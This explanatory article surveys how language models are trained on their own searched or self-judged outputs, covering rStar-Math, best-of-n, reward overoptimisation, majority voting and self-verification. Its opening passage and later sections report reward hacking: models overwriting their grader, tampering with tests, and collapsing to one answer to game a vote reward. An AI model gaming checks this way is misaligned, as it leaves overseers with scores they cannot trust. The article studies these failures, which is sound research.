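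Some models learn to exploit the checker instead of solving the task. In a study of logic puzzles, the task was to find a general rule that explained a set of examples, but the checker tested only whether each example had the right label. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule. In another study, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

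A small number of cheating answers in fine-tuning data can be enough to make a model start cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models were trained on worked answers, 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Removing the cheating answers with a check of real correctness prevented this, whereas a filter that relied on the compromised tests would have kept them.

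## How does reward-guided search improve the training examples?

A filter can only accept or reject whole answers, so its training data is limited to what the model wrote. Search uses a score, or reward, while the model is still writing. It compares many candidate answers or steps and devotes more computation to the promising ones. The resulting examples can be much better than the model's usual output, but the search can also favor bad answers that the score mistakenly rates highly.

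### Training a model to imitate its own search

The idea comes from programs that play board games. A chess player who calculates for a minute usually finds a better move than their first idea. Expert iteration, which Anthony and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a network to produce immediately the moves it could previously find only by searching. As Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, the network guides a search that finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network trains to imitate those moves, and the improved network then guides the next search.

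The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network takes a position and gives each move a probability p. It also estimates the result v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search simulates many continuations, favouring moves with a high probability, a high estimated value and few visits so far. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability π. If z is the actual result of the game, training minimises

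(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The second term is the fine-tuning loss from the introduction, with the search's probabilities as the target.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search visits them 10, 35 and 5 times. The training targets are each move's share of the visits, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so training moves probability from the first move to the second. If the network instead trained on moves sampled from its own probabilities, the expected gradient would be zero.

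AlphaZero began with random play and used no human games. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. The rules of chess kept it from reinforcing its own errors, because they determined which moves were legal and who had won. A language model has no short list of legal next steps, and many tasks have no rule that determines whether it has succeeded.

### Keeping the best of n answers

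The simplest search for a language model is best-of-n selection. The model writes n answers, a reward model (one trained to score outputs) scores them, and the developer trains the language model on the highest-scoring answer. Huang, Block and colleagues analysed a special case in which the score is the probability the model itself assigns to the answer.

The number of answers limits how far this selection can move a model in one round. Rank all the answers the model could give from worst to best, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere, while the best of n has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the winners and the original model is therefore

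∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is exact if no two answers have the same score, and an upper limit otherwise. For n = 16 it is about 1.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the winning answer ranks at the 94th percentile on average. For n = 1,000 it is only 5.9 nats.

The actual divergence can be much smaller than the limit. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and the reward model always scores it above wrong answers, the best of 16 samples is right 99.7% of the time, but the divergence is only 1.2 nats. This is almost the same as the log(1/0.3) for a perfect filter.

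Several rounds of mild selection can add up to very strong selection. If the model learns to reproduce the winners exactly, two rounds of best-of-16 have the same effect as one round of best-of-256, and five rounds of best-of-4 have the same effect as one round of best-of-1,024.

Best-of-n chooses among complete answers, so it rarely helps when a good answer needs many steps to go right. In the earlier ten-step example, a model that got each step right 40% of the time solved the whole problem about once in 9,500 attempts. If it instead writes eight candidates for each step and a perfect scorer chooses among them, at least one candidate is right 98% of the time, so the model solves the problem 84% of the time after writing only 80 steps. If the scorer misses an available right step one time in ten, the success rate is 29%. The model still writes every step, but the search can find solutions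 that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

### Searching over reasoning steps

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, used this kind of search to train small models in mathematics. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, belongs to the same family as AlphaZero's. The problem is the root of a tree, and each branch adds one step, which consists of a sentence of reasoning and some Python code. The program repeats four operations:

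1. **Selection.** Starting from the problem, the program repeatedly follows the step s with the highest value of

   UCT(s) = Q(s) + c √(ln N_parent / N(s))

Q(s) is the average score of earlier attempts that went through the step, N(s) is the number of visits to the step, and N_parent is the number of visits to the point before it. The constant c, which Guan and colleagues set to 2, controls how much the search favours steps it has rarely tried.
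2. **Expansion.** The model proposes eight possible next steps. The program runs each one's code together with the code from the earlier steps, and discards any step whose code fails.
3. **Evaluation.** The attempt continues to a final answer, which scores +1 if it matches the answer key and −1 if it doesn't. In later rounds, a trained model also gives each new step an initial score.
4. **Backing up.** The program adds the final score to the total for every step on the path and updates each step's average.

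Suppose the search has made ten attempts from some point. Eight went through step A and five of those succeeded, so A's average is 0.25. Two went through step B and one succeeded, so B's average is 0. The formula gives A a value of 1.32 and B a value of 2.15, so the search tries B next despite its lower average. After two more attempts through B fail, B's value falls to 1.08 and A's rises to 1.36, so the search returns to A.

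The model attempted each problem 16 times, and Guan and colleagues kept the two correct solutions with the highest average step scores as training examples. These scores rank a solution that relied on a step that usually fails below one whose steps usually succeed, which an answer key alone can't do. Lucky solutions are therefore less likely to enter the training data.

Guan and colleagues call the resulting solutions "step-by-step verified", which is too strong. Running the code shows that it doesn't crash, but it may still calculate the wrong quantity. The step scores also depend only on final answers, so a flawed shortcut that reliably gives the right answer gets a high score.

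### Scoring steps without human labels

A reward model for single steps, usually called a process reward model, needs examples of good and bad steps. Paying people to label them is expensive. The alternative is to have the language model finish a partial solution several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Checking these completions, called rollouts, requires only an answer key.

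The resulting labels measure whether this model can succeed from a step, so they can be wrong about the step itself. Suppose a step is correct but the model reaches the right answer from it only 10% of the time. Eight rollouts from that step will all fail 43% of the time. If the model reaches the right answer by luck from a wrong step 5% of the time, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed 34% of the time. A rule that accepts any step with at least one success would therefore mislabel many steps of both kinds.

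A forerunner of rStar-Math used such a rule but also measured progress. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, gave each partial solution a value v between 0 and 1, calculated step by step as

vₖ = max(vₖ₋₁ + wₖ, 0), where wₖ = (1 − 2rₖ)(1 − vₖ₋₁)/(mₖ + 1)

Here rₖ is 0 if the step leads to a right answer somewhere in the tree and 1 if it doesn't, and mₖ is the smallest number of steps still needed to reach a right answer. In a correct three-step solution, the value rises from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is wrong, the value falls from 1/3 to 0.11. A model trained to predict these values then guides the next search.

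The results were mixed. The table compares two rounds of this method with two rounds of ReST-EM, which uses an answer key to filter whole answers. The averages cover MATH, GPQA Diamond and C-Eval Hard, a set of difficult Chinese exam questions.

| Model | Average before | After filtering | After tree search | MATH before | After filtering | After tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 24.8% | 26.8% | 29.0% | 20.8% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
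| Mistral-7B (MetaMATH) | 22.3% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 29.3% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| SciGLM-6B | 33.6% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 23.9% |

Tree search had the best average for all three models. But two of the three scored lower on MATH after training, even though the training questions were mainly mathematical. The untrained LLaMA model averaged 29.0% when its prompt contained a few worked examples, the same as after two rounds of training, so some of its improvement may have come from learning how to present answers.

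Guan and colleagues changed how the reward model learns from the step scores. They argue that these averages are too noisy to grade steps precisely but can reliably separate good steps from bad ones. For example, suppose one step leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%. With 16 rollouts each, the worse step scores at least as high as the better one about 35% of the time. If the rates are 90% and 10%, this almost never happens.

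They therefore trained on pairs. At each point in a solution, they took the two steps with the highest averages and the two with the lowest, requiring the good ones to lead to a right answer and the bad ones to a wrong answer. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(score of good step − score of bad step)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training only has to put the good step above the bad one, without matching a noisy number.

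Training the reward model on pairs helped only slightly. With the final model and tree search at test time, accuracy on MATH was 89.4% with the reward model trained on pairs and 88.2% with one trained to predict the averages. Accuracy was 82.6% with a reward model that scored only complete answers, but it picked the best of n answers instead of guiding a tree search, so the lower accuracy may come from the type of reward model or from how it was used.

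### rStar-Math round by round

Guan and colleagues ran four rounds on 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. In each round they fine-tuned the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the latest solutions and trained a new step scorer. They tested each model both with and without search:

| Round | Model that wrote the solutions | Training problems solved | Olympiad problems solved | MATH without search | MATH with search | AIME 2024 without search | AIME 2024 with search |
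|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | – | – | – | 58.8% | – | 0.0% | – |
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (236B) | 60% | 21% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 7B model from round 1 | 67% | 56% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 7B model from round 2 | 78% | 62% | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 7B model from round 3 | 90% | 81% | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

The first round used an external teacher, although the paper presents the method as improvement without distillation from a superior model. That teacher, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, is more than 30 times as large as the student and scored 75.3% on MATH. GPT-4 also wrote some of the problems. The 7B model's MATH score without search rose by 19.6 points, 10.8 of them in the first round. The other 8.8 came from solutions the model found through its own searches and took it past its teacher, which ordinary imitation of that teacher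 would be unlikely to do.

Much of the score with search comes from the step scorer. When Guan and colleagues kept the 7B model from round 1 and replaced only its scorer with the one from round 4, its MATH score with search rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. The better scorer is useful at test time, but because of it, the headline score of 89.4% overstates how much the model learned to do unaided. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the final model without search scored 89.7%, slightly below the original model's 91.6%.

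The number of solved training problems also rose partly because the searches became longer. The first round used 8 attempts per problem, and later rounds used 16, with another 16 if none succeeded. After the third round, 38% of the olympiad problems were still unsolved. In the fourth, the researchers allowed up to 128 attempts on the hardest problems. These extra attempts reduce the loss of hard questions that plain filtering causes.

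When the answer key is wrong, an attempt can match it only by making a mistake, and longer searches make this more likely because they include more attempts. Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved after the fourth round and found that the key was wrong for 19. They reduced the risk of rewarding such mistakes by removing machine-written problems on which fewer than half of the solutions matched the key, though this presumably removed some hard but valid problems too.

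The most relevant comparison for self-distillation concerns how to choose the training examples. Guan and colleagues trained the original 7B model on solutions from different sources and tested it without search:

| Training solutions | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath, with solutions from GPT-4 | 69.6% | 10.0% | 37.2% |
| Two random correct solutions per problem from the round-3 model | 72.4% | 10.0% | 41.0% |
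| The two best correct solutions among 32, according to a reward model | 73.4% | 13.3% | 44.7% |
| The two best correct solutions from tree search | 78.4% | 26.7% | 47.1% |

Choosing the best of 32 solutions scored one point higher on MATH than answer checking alone, and tree search scored five points higher still. The large gain on AIME was measured on only 30 problems, and on AMC 2023, another competition, tree search and best-of-32 tied at 47.5%. Tree search probably also solved more of the hard training problems, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its advantage came from better steps.

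### Proofs and games, where the reward is exact

Search is safest when the final check accepts no flawed solutions. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) calls mathematics an ideal testbed because its solutions are verifiable, but an ordinary answer key verifies only the result. When a formal proof is written in the language Lean, a program checks every step, so a proof with an invalid step gets no reward even if its conclusion is true.

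Google DeepMind (2024) used Lean in AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. According to Nature Asia (2025), DeepMind automatically translated mathematical statements into Lean to produce 80 million training problems. AlphaProof then learned to prove them through reinforcement learning. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

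An automatic translation may get a statement wrong, but this does less damage than a wrong answer key, which rewards incorrect reasoning. If AlphaProof proves a mistranslated statement, the proof is still valid for the translated statement, so the model trains on correct reasoning about a slightly different problem.

Board games also give exact rewards, and Molfetta and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn general reasoning from these games. They trained separate networks to play by search, with 50 simulations per position. A program turned the results into text that explained the chosen move, an alternative and the opponent's likely reply. It replayed each explanation under the rules of the game and discarded any it couldn't reproduce. Training on these texts, which contained no mathematics problems, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics tests from 24.1% to 36.6%.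 The model's win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%.

The game networks are external teachers, so this is not self-distillation. The gains also varied between models. Qwen3-4B-Base had no instruction training, so part of its gain may again come from better-presented answers.

A March 2026 experiment kept the search within the language model itself. According to a Korean summary of *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO*, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct searched for solutions to Countdown puzzles, in which players combine four numbers to reach a target, and then trained on the results. Without search at test time, it solved 11.3% of the puzzles, compared with 7.7% after best-of-n training, 8.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 3.1% before training.

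On GSM8K, however, search made little difference. A model can often solve a school arithmetic problem in one attempt, whereas Countdown has many possible combinations and few solutions, so exploring branches is useful there. The summary also suggests that earlier attempts with language models may have disappointed because they used UCT, whose bonus for rarely tried steps ignores the probability the model assigns to each step. AlphaZero's formula multiplies the bonus by that probability. This weighting should matter more for language than for chess, since most continuations of a sentence are useless.

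### Why more search can select worse answers

Most rewards are less exact than Lean's, and search looks for whatever scores highest, including mistakes in the scoring. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 69% are wrong in ordinary ways and 1% are wrong but contain something that the reward model overrates. If it scores these answers highest, followed by the right ones, the best of n turns out as follows:

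| Answers compared | Winner is right | Winner exploits the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 4 | 73% | 4% |
| 16 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

More search helps at first because it is more likely to find a right answer, but later does harm because it is also more likely to find an exploit. With many samples, a filter that accepted both right answers and exploits would do better here, because only one in 31 accepted answers would be an exploit, however many samples the model wrote.

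The harm can also build up over rounds. If the model copies the selected answers exactly, two rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-256, so the share of right answers would fall from 85% after the first round to 8% after the second.

Experiments have found curves with this shape. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model to choose among solutions to GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. They attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly.

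Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model took the place of human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. The researchers then selected or trained answers to please a small model and tracked the large model's score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the large model's score changed by roughly

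- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. For best-of-n, the true gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, while the small model's score keeps rising. Because d is a square root, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

rStar-Math showed no such decline in the range that Guan and colleagues tested. Increasing the number of searched solutions from 8 to 64 at test time raised the MATH score from 89.4% to 90.0%, so accuracy was levelling off. A decline might still appear with many more.

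Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Better reward models.** Gao and colleagues found less over-optimisation with larger reward models and more training data. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't improve the true score at a given divergence, and acted much like stopping earlier.
- **Several reward models.** Coste and colleagues (2023) chose answers by the lowest score from a group of reward models, so an exploit had to fool all of them. This nearly eliminated over-optimisation in their best-of-n experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such groups reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the models share some errors.
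- **Voting among the top answers.** Cobbe and colleagues let the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, so a single overrated solution couldn't win alone.
- **Retraining the scorer.** Guan and colleagues and Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues trained their step scorers on new search results after every round. The scorer could then learn from highly rated steps that had led to wrong answers.
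- **Leaving the final decision to an outside check.** In rStar-Math, the step scorer guided the search, but a solution could enter the training data only if its answer matched the key.

The outside check seems the most useful of these for self-distillation because a step that fools the scorer can't put a wrong answer into the training data unless the answer key is wrong too. Such a step still wastes some of the search, and flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer can still get through.

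The quality of that check also determines whether more search is worthwhile. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* tested this on programming problems by sampling either 8 or 32 programs per problem. It then kept either the programs that passed every test (the strict filter) or those that passed at least half but not all (the partial filter). Each of the four resulting training sets contained 900 programs, and the researchers trained eight models on each set.

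Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 32 raised pass@1 on new problems by 1.62 points with the strict filter (uncertainty range 0.72 to 2.60) and by 0.31 points with the partial filter, a change that could easily have been zero. The strict filter with 8 samples beat the partial filter with 32 by 1.78 points. Since the training sets were the same size, the extra samples probably helped by supplying correct programs for problems that had none before. The partial filter could add only programs that failed at least one test.

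Neither filter picked the highest-scoring program, so this result doesn't show that more search does harm. The partial filter was also unusually poor because it excluded every fully correct program. A lenient filter that also accepted those programs would probably benefit somewhat from extra samples, though less than a strict one.

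## Can the model's own judgement replace an outside check?

A developer who has neither an answer key nor tests can ask the model to judge its own answers, then train it on those it accepts. This helps only if the accepted answers are right more often than the model's average answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the difference the verifier gain. Suppose a share a of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share T of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones. Then

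gain = precision − a = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

As with an imperfect test suite, the gain is positive whenever T exceeds F, but its size depends heavily on F. If a model is right half the time and accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, 90% of the accepted answers are right. If it instead accepts 70% of its wrong answers, that share falls to 56%.

The judge also has to tell right answers from wrong ones on the same question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on equally many hard ones, and it accepts every answer to the easy questions and none to the hard ones. Precision is then 90%, compared with an average accuracy of 50%, but the whole gain comes from removing the hard questions, since the filter hasn't separated right answers from wrong ones on any question.

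### The gap between generating and verifying

Self-judging assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring the generation-verification gap, which is the change in the average score of a model's answers after they are filtered or reweighted by the model's own verdicts. The study drew 128 answers per question from models without instruction training and had each model judge each of its own answers once.

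In mathematics, medium-sized and large models gained from their own verdicts if they wrote out their reasons first, while the smallest models mostly gained nothing. With one such method, the gap grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training, when measured as a share of the possible improvement. Trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles gave a different picture. The table shows Qwen-2 models, with gaps in percentage points:

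| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

Song and colleagues explain the trivia result by noting that producing and checking an answer require the same knowledge. Only the largest models could reliably check a finished Sudoku grid, even though checking a grid against the rules should be easier than solving it.

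*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) finds a gap between recognising and producing facts, too. It trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. All the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and with enough training the gap usually closed. During further training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to recognise them.

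This qualifies the trivia result but doesn't overturn it for self-distillation. The researchers supplied the wrong answers that the models had to reject, and a model is probably worse at rejecting its own mistakes. Early in training, the models also produced almost no right answers, so a filter would have had almost nothing to keep. Recognition can also go out of date. After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one too.

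Reasoning models seem to gain least from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that self-judging gave smaller gains than judging by a model from another family. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from self-judging. Qwen3 already checked its work while solving problems in 96% of its answers, and the DeepSeek-R1 models did so in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate verdict may therefore add little to these checks.

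### Rewarding the commonest answer

In majority voting, the model answers a question several times and the most common final answer is treated as correct, so the model never has to judge an answer explicitly. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues used these votes in 2022 to choose text for fine-tuning. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues used the vote as a continually updated reward, in a method they called test-time reinforcement learning. Developers can apply this method even to the test questions because it needs no labels.

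The vote rewards the most common answer, whether or not it is right. In the earlier two-answer example, the wrong answer has a probability of 70% and wins about 90% of votes among nine samples. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of training on such a vote. Full optimisation against one vote multiplies the winner's odds by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the current model. With β = 1, a wrong answer at 70% rises to about 86%, 95% and 98% over three rounds if it wins each vote.

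They prove that all the probability eventually goes to the answer that wins the first vote, if that answer keeps winning and each update raises its probability. Voting thus entrenches consistent errors much as sharpening does. Unlike sharpening, voting doesn't change the relative probabilities of the different solutions that reach the winning answer.

Self-training can still work well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using votes among 32 of its own answers to each question. Its average accuracy on three unseen competition tests roughly doubled at the peak. Voting did about as well as training with the true answers on two of the three training sets. On the third, DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with the true answers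 kept improving the model.

The doubling probably overstates what the model learned. As noted earlier, lowering this model's temperature can raise its mathematics score by 20 points without any training, and voting, like a lower temperature, concentrates probability on the most common answers. The comparison with true answers is more informative because both versions started from the same model.

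After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. It earned full reward because all its answers agreed. He et al. saw the same rise and fall in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They varied the temperature, batch size, penalty and number of samples, but even the most stable settings only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000.

The collapse is worse than the theorem predicts. If the answer that won the first vote on each question had kept winning, accuracy would have settled at the accuracy of that first vote. In the earlier example of 100 questions, that would be 60% rather than close to zero. The winning answers must therefore have changed during training, probably because the questions share the network's parameters, and learning one answer for all of them is an easier way to reach agreement than solving each one.

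The effect of training set size fits this explanation. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more led the model to exploit the vote. With few problems, the network can memorise a separate answer to each. He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the winning answers were wrong, and scores on two other tests still improved, which learning right answers can't explain. The model may have learned to present its answers properly, or become more consistent on other questions where its most common answer was right.

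### Three checks by the same model

Lee and Liang's Self-Verified Distillation asks the model for explicit verdicts. The model writes eight solutions to each question, and each solution must pass three checks:

1. **Cycle consistency.** The model reconstructs the question from the solution alone, then judges whether it matches the original.
2. **Factuality.** The model looks for errors of fact or logic.
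3. **Correctness.** The model judges whether the solution is right.

The model repeats each check five times, and a solution enters the training set only if it passes every time. No one supplies answers, test results or verdicts from another model.

For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another mathematics competition. The average gain is 8.4 points. The abstract gives 16.7, which is the sum of the two gains, and it adds up the science and programming gains in the same way. With a simpler filter that only asked five times whether the solution was correct, the average gain was 4.9 points. The table shows average gains with all three checks:

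| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The smallest model's gain in science may come mainly from learning to finish its answers in the right form, rather than from getting better at science. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 16.7% to 26.4%, but each question has four options, so random guessing would give 25%. Its score on the other science test fell slightly.

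Training on unfiltered answers had also raised the 4B model's mathematics and science scores, so some of its gains did not depend on the filter. Filtering the training answers with the three checks added a further 7 points on AIME 2026, 4.3 on GPQA Diamond and about 6 on each of the newer programming tests. The untrained model scored 68.0% on AIME 2026 and 45.3% on HMMT when the same checks were used only to select answers at test time. Training therefore seems mainly to have taught the model to produce the kind of answers the filter selects.

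These results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models gain almost nothing from judging themselves. But Lu and colleagues used one verdict per answer and a much shorter length limit, while Lee and Liang required several different checks to all agree. With the simple filter, the 4B model scored only 2.4 points higher on AIME 2026 than after unfiltered training, which is closer to Lu and colleagues' finding.

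A calculation shows what unanimity can and can't do. Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are right, 30 contain a slip and 10 rest on a misconception that the judge shares. A single verdict accepts a right solution 97% of the time, a slip 60% of the time and the misconception 98% of the time. If the verdicts vary independently, 15 of them give:

| | Right solutions accepted | Slips accepted | Misconceptions accepted | Precision |
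|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 58.2 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 68% |
| Fifteen unanimous verdicts | 38.0 | 0.01 | 7.4 | 84% |

Repetition removes the errors the judge is unsure about but leaves those it makes consistently. It also rejects more than a third of the correct solutions. Lee and Liang found that a strict filter could leave too little training data when the model wrote only a few solutions per question.

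### Confidence and hidden states

A developer can also use signals from inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to its answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical defence of self-rewarding, uses an answer's log-probability as the reward, which leads to the sharpening described earlier.

Such rewards can also have side effects on style. He et al. found that rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, since each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. In a separate test, they trained on 25 mathematics problems one at a time with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

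InFlow, a method from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, looks for answers that change instead of answers that are certain. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a collection of multiple-choice questions. The program records its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes, at the final answer token.
2. For each question, the program finds three others with similar hidden states and confident answers. Certainty is 1 − H/log m, where H is the entropy over the m options. With four options at 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.32.
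3. The model answers the question again, this time with those three examples in its prompt.
4. The program keeps the 20% of questions on which the probabilities of the options changed most.
5. The model with the examples acts as teacher, and the model without them as student.

InFlow raised the accuracy of four models by 1.0 to 3.2 points. Average accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 60.2% after training on all the questions, so the selection added little.

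A large change in a model's answers isn't necessarily a correction. Among the questions selected for Qwen3-4B, the examples turned 36% of the answers from wrong to right and 23% from right to wrong. That 23% included every answer the model had initially got right. The teacher's answers were still wrong 64% of the time, but they were right more often than the student's, as the condition for improvement requires. For Llama-3.1-8B, 26% of the answers went from wrong to right and 27% from right to wrong. Its accuracy rose by 1.0 point after 250 updates but declined after 500.

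### When generator and judge share blind spots

A model judging answers is most likely to miss the errors it would make itself. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with six models that answered questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. If a judge accepted half of the other models' wrong answers, it would accept about 70% to 90% of its own at these ratios.

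Hiding the answer from the judge didn't solve the problem. When the models answered again without seeing their first attempts, they repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of the cases they first got wrong. Medical images are an unusually hard case, since false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general image questions.

Text models show the same pattern. Lu and colleagues found that models accepted more wrong answers from other models whose solutions were more similar to their own. Reinforcement learning on reasoning made this worse within a model family. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected errors least often in its own solutions. It also accepted correct steps more often in its own solutions than in GPT-5's, so part of the difference may be general leniency towards familiar reasoning.

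Models can also favour their own text for reasons other than correctness. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and prefer their own output. This preference could reinforce artefacts even when every accepted answer is right.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that the errors a judge misses will remain however often the process repeats. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and the judge misses 20% of those errors, about 6% of answers will stay wrong. This estimate assumes that the judge's blind spot stays the same size, but the blind spot can grow when the accepted answers become training data, because the missed errors then count as correct examples.

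### Loops that reward themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model goes through several rounds of writing multiple responses to each prompt, scoring them itself and training to prefer the high-scoring ones. The model became better at judging responses as well as writing them. The paper calls this "a kind of virtuous circle" but says the improvement will probably level off.

Later work found that a model's own judgement can stop helping after a few rounds. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge and retrain themselves on GSM8K. The generation-verification gap, which measures how much a model's answers improve when it filters them itself, fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, even for the 72B model. For the 7B model, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right) rose for small k but fell for large k, possibly because the judge rejected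 rare right answers. *CREAM* (2024) reports that small models' gains from self-rewarding can fade after several rounds and suggests that bias accumulates in the rewards.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to make a model a better judge by having it judge its own verdicts. After two rounds, the average score it gave responses had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When comparing two of its verdicts, it had also begun to prefer the one with the higher score nearly every time. When almost every response scores near the maximum, the scores can hardly separate good responses from bad ones, though higher scores don't prove that the responses got worse.

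The earlier calculation shows how a small bias can build up. The 15 verdicts accepted 74% of the misconceptions but 63% of the right solutions. If the model copies the accepted mix exactly, accuracy rises from 60% to 84% in the first round because the slips disappear. After that, the misconception becomes slightly more common every round. Accuracy falls to about 74% after five rounds and 56% after ten, which is below the original 60%.

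A model's own judgement can also preserve errors when no training is involved. Jin and colleagues had models revise their answers over five turns, based on their own verdicts. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted by the model, and at most 6% ended up right.

### Ways to make self-judging safer

One remedy is to combine different kinds of check, since they don't all miss the same errors. For Qwen-2 1.5B, Song and colleagues found a gap of 5.3 points when the model labelled answers as correct or incorrect, and 2.8 points when it explained and scored them. Keeping only the answers that passed both checks raised the gap to 7.7 points. Combining checks helped larger models less.

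Another approach is to replace the general verdict with a specific test. Jin and colleagues had the model answer the question again from scratch, then identify a visual detail that would decide between the two answers. A new run examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer. In a first trial, this rejected 24% of the wrongly accepted answers, but also 12% of the rightly accepted ones. A refined version reduced false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with the best alternative that hid the answer from the judge. The test still depends on the same model seeing the detail correctly.

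Self-judging may work better on puzzles that are easy to check. He et al. had Qwen3-1.7B judge its own solutions to Countdown puzzles, which take only simple arithmetic to check. Its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80% without the collapse seen with voting. However, it is unclear from the paper whether the true scoring program also contributed to the reward.

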